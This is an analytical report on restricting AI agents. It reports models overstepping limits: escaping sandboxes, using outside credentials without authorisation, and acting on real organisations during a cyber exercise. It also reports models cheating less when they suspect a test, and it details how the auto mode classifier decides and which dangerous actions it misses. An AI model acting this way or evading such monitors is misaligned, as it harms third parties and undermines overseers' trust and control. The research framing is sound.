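The most direct evidence on current models comes from Anthropic. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness. Something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help the model finish. The test has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Some tasks sound urgent, but none include instructions to leave the sandbox or permission to use what is outside. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the first, and the models run without Anthropic's product safeguards.

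Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The later DoNews report gives two other measures. Opus 5.5, its sister models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The older Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 did so in 12.7% and 25.8%, respectively.

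Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described it, stated its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses and had software check each action before it ran. With all three measures together, unauthorised use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. These measures do not replace repairing the sandbox, and the test does not estimate how often models escape in ordinary use. But an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox weakness to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

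### Provoked or revealed

When an agent works around a restriction, the restriction may have provoked the attempt, or it may have exposed a tendency the agent already had. Removing the restriction solves the problem only in the first case. In the second, removing it lets the agent do the same thing more easily and deprives the developer of a warning.

Restrictions can clearly provoke workarounds in simple learners. An agent in the off-switch test has no reason to step on the button unless someone might interrupt it. Such workarounds arise only if the restriction is present during training and the algorithm takes it into account.

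The evidence on language models mostly suggests that they tend to take forbidden actions even before anything blocks them. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' study, models preferred forbidden calls when nothing had blocked them. The one example Yu and colleagues published of a model getting round the transfer limit came from the setting without enforcement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case with even less restriction. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

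Blocking may still provoke a model into breaking other rules. A model that has learned to finish tasks by any available means may show this only when something blocks it, in which case both readings are partly right. Yu and colleagues came close to testing this directly by using the same requests with and without blocking. But they gave the model the same observations in both settings, so it never received a refusal it could react to. A better test would show the model the refusal, then compare the other rules it broke with those it broke in an unblocked run of the same task.

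The results on instructions also suggest that unclear permissions cause some boundary-crossing. They can't explain all of it, since Llama's instructions set an explicit limit and it still broke that limit in most trials for three of the five types.

### Fewer workarounds or more suspicion

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is much too large to be chance. In 1,700 scenarios, it would be a fall from about 660 cases to about 50. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 would be about three cases, which is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so a model can become better at finding weaknesses and still use them less in a test. Anthropic has not established why, but suggests that training on examples and tasks involving boundaries may have contributed.

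But Mythos 5.2 also suspects more often that it is being tested. Anthropic found that this suspicion appeared to shape a choice in 43% of its transcripts from a separate behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), who cites this finding in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

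An informal experiment suggests how large this effect might be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from a single task.

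If suspicion reduced Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources by the same proportion, and the model suspected a test in every sandbox scenario, its rate without suspicion would be about 15%, still well below 39%. For suspicion to explain the entire fall from 39% to 3.1%, the model would have to suspect a test in at least 92% of scenarios and use nothing from outside in any of them. Suspicion also doesn't easily explain why Opus 5.5 misused outside resources so much less than Mythos 5.1, since the audit found nearly the same amount of suspicion in both. Real improvement therefore probably accounts for much of the fall, but the rate may be higher than 3.1% when the model believes its work is real.

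It could also be too high, because a model that thinks it is in a test may overstep its limits more often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

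## Who presses for restrictions to be removed, and who for keeping them

Agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems gives developers a reason to restrict them, but restrictions take time and money and sometimes drive customers away. People were arguing about which pressure would be stronger years before today's agents existed. Some expected competition to gradually remove any limit on an AI system, while others thought bounded systems could do everything people need.

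### The case that limits lose out

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the three researchers who defined options, argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first and holds them back later. He points out that the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search instead of human understanding of the game. Programs for the board game Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, and in speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so search and learning, which can use more of it, keep improving, while built-in knowledge "plateaus and even inhibits further progress" in the long run.

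A hand-picked action list or a ready-made skill is the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton argues against. His argument fits OpenAI Five, whose potential rose as its network took over scripted actions, and the coding agents that now do well with bash alone. But designers added those scripts and tools to help the agent perform. A rule against emailing customer data to strangers is there to prevent harm, and a more skilful agent may need it more. Sutton's argument therefore supports dropping shortcuts as agents improve, but not dropping rules like this one.

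*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on safety limits by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, responds to an idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that even very advanced AI could work as a "tool", with people carrying out the actions they approved of. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide, whereas an agent would also drive the route.

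Gwern's first objection is economic. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, a faster AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. Suppose an agent works on a task for nine minutes and a person takes one minute to approve the result. Dropping the approval saves a tenth of the time. If a better agent needs only 54 seconds, dropping the approval more than doubles the speed. So the pressure to remove the person grows as the agent improves.

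The second objection is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and what to look up. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since a tool is an agent that only answers questions. This is the performance-ceiling argument again, and it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also leaves out the damage each system might cause while learning.

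Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Some of the people most worried about advanced AI agree about the pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page by safety advocates on the If Anyone Builds It site, also says that laboratories build agents because it makes business sense, since users want them.

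### The case for bounded systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs a general agent. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every ability. Drexler proposes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that includes a service for developing new ones. He argues that this collection could do whatever a general agent could, and concludes that general agents "offer no compelling value".

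He also rejects the assumption that better performance requires looser constraints, arguing that for a bounded task, "The stronger the optimization, the stronger the constraints." A translation system optimised for speed and accuracy would do no planning irrelevant to translation. Separate components also have safety advantages, because developers can test each one, limit the information it receives, and have independently built systems check one another's work.

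The argument is weakest for open-ended goals, such as having an AI system make as much money as possible by whatever means it can find, because these don't call for a bounded service. Drexler acknowledges that people may build agents to pursue such goals and that these agents would be especially hard to manage. He sees no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and expects someone to build general agents unless others actively prevent it. In a retrospective four years later, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he wrote that his model fitted reality "quite well", though language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated.

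Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further and proposes an AI system that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe agency as depending on intelligence, goals and "affordances" (the scope of available actions), which all come in degrees. They claim that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would keep its intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to calculate how probable an answer is.

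The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Like a shield, it would block any action whose estimated risk was above a threshold. It would estimate that risk by weighing every plausible explanation of the evidence, not just the most likely one. Suppose an agent tries to delete a database that is probably a disposable copy but has a 10% chance of being the live one. A guardrail that assumed the most likely case would allow the deletion, but the Scientist AI would put the risk at about 10% and block it if the threshold were 1%.

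Bengio and colleagues recognize that someone could undo the restriction with a short program that repeatedly queries the Scientist AI about what an agent would do next and then carries out the answer. The program would then be taking the step that Karnofsky wanted to leave to people. They would use another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions, but they say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. Like Gwern, they do not expect a safer design to win simply because it is safer.

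### The safety tax

The guardrail in the database example would block ten deletions to prevent one disaster. Researchers call what a developer gives up for safety a *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. The term can cover performance, time and money, but most of the research measures only the ability a language model loses when developers train it to be safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes in its definition the claim that such training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance.

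Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in models trained to reason at length before answering. They further trained s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version of the training data, DirectRefusal, each response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the responses contained long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks and the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that got a harmful answer.

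| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Losing accuracy doesn't guarantee a safer model, though. On another model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

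Later work casts doubt on whether the loss is inevitable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of it to training examples written by another model or a person. Rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output raised average reasoning accuracy with DirectRefusal by 30.2% compared with ordinary training, and preserved the safety gains.

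Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead change the training steps. They define the tax as

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

where J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its parameters before safety training and θ its parameters afterwards. At every step, their method calculates one change to the parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change. In a model with just two parameters, the safety change might be (3, −2) and the reasoning change (0, 1). The −2 would undo progress in reasoning, so the method uses (3, 0) instead. In tests on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, safety improved without a loss of general reasoning. The mathematical guarantee is more limited, since it holds only approximately, for small steps.

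Unlike safety training, which changes the model itself, a permission rule leaves the model's abilities intact and has a downside only when it blocks or delays a useful action. A developer can therefore lift the rule for one customer or one task, which makes it easier to reduce that downside but also to remove the protection.

### When a restriction pays for itself

A company that deploys an agent has a financial reason to keep a restriction if

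s · p · L > c

where p is the amount by which the restriction lowers the chance of an incident per task, L is the loss from an incident, s is the share of that loss that the company bears, and c is the cost of the restriction per task.

Suppose that requiring approval for payments prevents a $2,000 incident in one task out of 1,000, which saves an average of $2 a task. If the approval costs $1 a task in staff time and delay, a company that bears the whole loss will keep it. A company that bears only 30% of the loss will drop it, because the approval saves that company only $0.60 a task. Over 1,000 tasks, dropping the approval saves the company $1,000 and exposes it to $600 in losses, so it gains $400. Its customers and others lose $1,400, which makes the net loss $1,000.

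Now suppose an automated check prevents only 80% of these incidents but costs $0.10 a task.

| Restriction | Share of loss the company bears | Worth to the company per task | Cost per task | Net gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | 100% | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Approval by a person | 30% | $0.60 | $1.00 | −$0.40 |
| Automated check | 100% | $1.60 | $0.10 | $1.50 |
| Automated check | 30% | $0.48 | $0.10 | $0.38 |

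The automated check is the better choice for the company in both cases, even though it lets more incidents through. A company that replaces a restriction is therefore not necessarily being careless.

Law, customers and competitors can also affect whether the company keeps the approval step. Liability law raises s, and in this example the company would keep the step if it bore more than half of the loss. A customer who refuses to buy without the step makes it more valuable. Competition raises c, because slow agents lose customers to faster ones, but a rule that binds every competitor removes that part of the cost.

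The formula is least reliable for disasters. Nobody knows p for an event that has never happened, and a company can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage will pay for at most 1% of it, even if it is legally liable for all of it.

### What people do with approval prompts

The most detailed evidence on users comes from Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it originally asked for approval by default before every shell command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

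A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they read some requests, but they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

Their settings are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study, says new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. It also says people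 gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

Anthropic also tested attention directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring, and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than most users, so these figures probably understate how careful people are with their own code. Those lower stakes less easily explain why the rejection rate fell within sessions.

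Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It let through only six that the testers blocked.

Auto mode lets harmless operations such as reading files go ahead and sends riskier ones to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If its first answer is to block, it reconsiders the action with more reasoning. It sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

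The second look makes the classifier block fewer harmless actions but miss more dangerous ones. In the tests Anthropic described when it built the system, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real work. With the second look, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones, or about nine out of 52. It usually identified the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly classified them as ones the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every command.

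Results from everyday use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. At the payroll company Gusto, one of the customers in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic counts this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if it still blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 30 harmless actions would have an 11% chance of at least one mistaken block, so mistakes alone could account for the figure.

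### Agents with access to everything

Consumer agents with broad access to people's accounts, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, create the same pressure to loosen a different restriction, the limit on account access. An assistant that can read a calendar but can't send email is unable to reschedule a meeting. Much of the value and much of the danger come from combining accounts. Five accounts form ten pairs, and an agent could usefully move information or leak it between any of them. Since the user bears much of the loss if something goes wrong, the company offering the agent may find broad access worthwhile even when the user would be better off without it.

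Business customers have more reason to insist on limits, because they answer for their own clients' data. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, imagines a small jewellery maker that asks an agent to "increase visibility". The agent negotiates contracts with large retailers, which then expect far more jewellery than the business can make. Voloshin's "intern test" puts least privilege in everyday terms. An intern summarising jewellery trends doesn't need the client list or the power to sign contracts.

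Voloshin runs a company that helps businesses integrate AI, so he stands to gain by persuading them they need careful engineering. But he also cites a McKinsey survey from August 2026 in which 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, while only 37% said it had contributed to their company's earnings. If broad access doesn't reliably raise earnings, companies give up less by restricting it.

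Government guidance can turn this sort of advice into a routine requirement. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, describes a framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. An organisation lists what its agent can do, such as running code, making payments or publishing official statements, then identifies the risks of each ability and the controls for them. Some controls are compulsory for any organisation that adopts the framework, others can be adapted, and a third set is for high-risk systems. An agent that only searches the web gets a lighter review than one that can spend money.

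Khoo and colleagues base the controls on abilities instead of tools because several tools may do the same thing, and one tool may do many things. Rules for each tool would soon be out of date and would often be too strict. Their framework therefore supports restrictions but not long lists of them. It is guidance for organisations, not a law. Khoo and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST set out principles without specifying technical measures of this kind.

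### When safeguards stop the defenders

Some of the angriest complaints about restrictions come from people who are trying to make software safer. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, a senior engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for weaknesses in his own product. Claude Code found one that needed a single-line fix, but then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. He had run into similar trouble when he wanted to test whether published attacks would work against his systems.

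Anthropic runs a verification programme for people who do this kind of work. The engineer objected that applicants had to wait several business days, show a passport or identity card, and give up any exemption from data storage, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights are public, which confirmed the weakness and helped him fix it. He argues that criminals can do the same without asking permission.

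This is one person's experience, but it shows why such safeguards are hard to design. An attacker and a defender may make the same request, just as a command to reset a database may be routine or catastrophic. Verification lets the developer treat attackers and defenders differently, but defenders have to spend time on it and give up some privacy.

The engineer's point about criminals matters when estimating the safeguard's benefit. If nine out of ten attackers who are refused get the same help from another model, a safeguard that seemed to prevent $2 of loss per task prevents only $0.20. The argument is strong for simple weaknesses like the one in his product, which an open model could find, but it doesn't apply to attacks that only the most capable closed models can carry out.

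### Keeping a model inside the company

The most drastic restriction a laboratory can impose, short of not training a model, is not releasing it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios news report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees worried that executives would put profit before safety.

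Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would limit who can use a model but not what it can do for its users, and a laboratory's own staff may give it access to valuable code and computers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills also attributes some of the industry's worst incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

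OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These statements leave each company free to decide how much disadvantage it will accept from a delay.

A company that holds back alone also risks losing customers to one that doesn't. This may be why some people at the laboratories favour limits on all companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Mills describes another possibility, in which companies would keep their most capable models in-house and outsiders would use them through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. That would bring the industry closer to the bounded services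 that Drexler had in mind.

### Fewer prompts, finer rules

So far, developers seem to have replaced restrictions more often than they have removed them, and they have tightened some. The same change can loosen a restriction for one user and tighten it for another. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individuals and small teams using Claude Code. The agent now acts more freely for users who had been approving every command. But it is more restricted for users who had allowed it to run any Python program, because auto mode ignores such broad rules and uses a classifier to check the commands. The classifier also blocks the agent from sending code or passwords to outside destinations, even if the user asks for it.

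The new rules depend on circumstances that the old prompts left the user to assess. For example, the classifier checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent publishes code there, and it receives information about which unsaved work would be lost before the agent discards changes to a project. Such checks can allow routine uses of a command while blocking harmful ones.

Gwern was right that people would become a bottleneck and that developers would look for ways to remove them from the loop. But another restriction replaced them, Anthropic's classifier, which partly resembles the guardrail Bengio and colleagues proposed. They wanted a system without goals that was at least as capable as the agent it guarded, whereas the classifier first ran on Sonnet 4.6, an ordinary language model that was not Anthropic's strongest.

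Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan kept more control over auto mode. It was optional for them at first, to give their administrators time to review it, and they can still switch it off for everyone. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions. A mistake there can do so much harm that human review may be worthwhile even if it is slow and imperfect.
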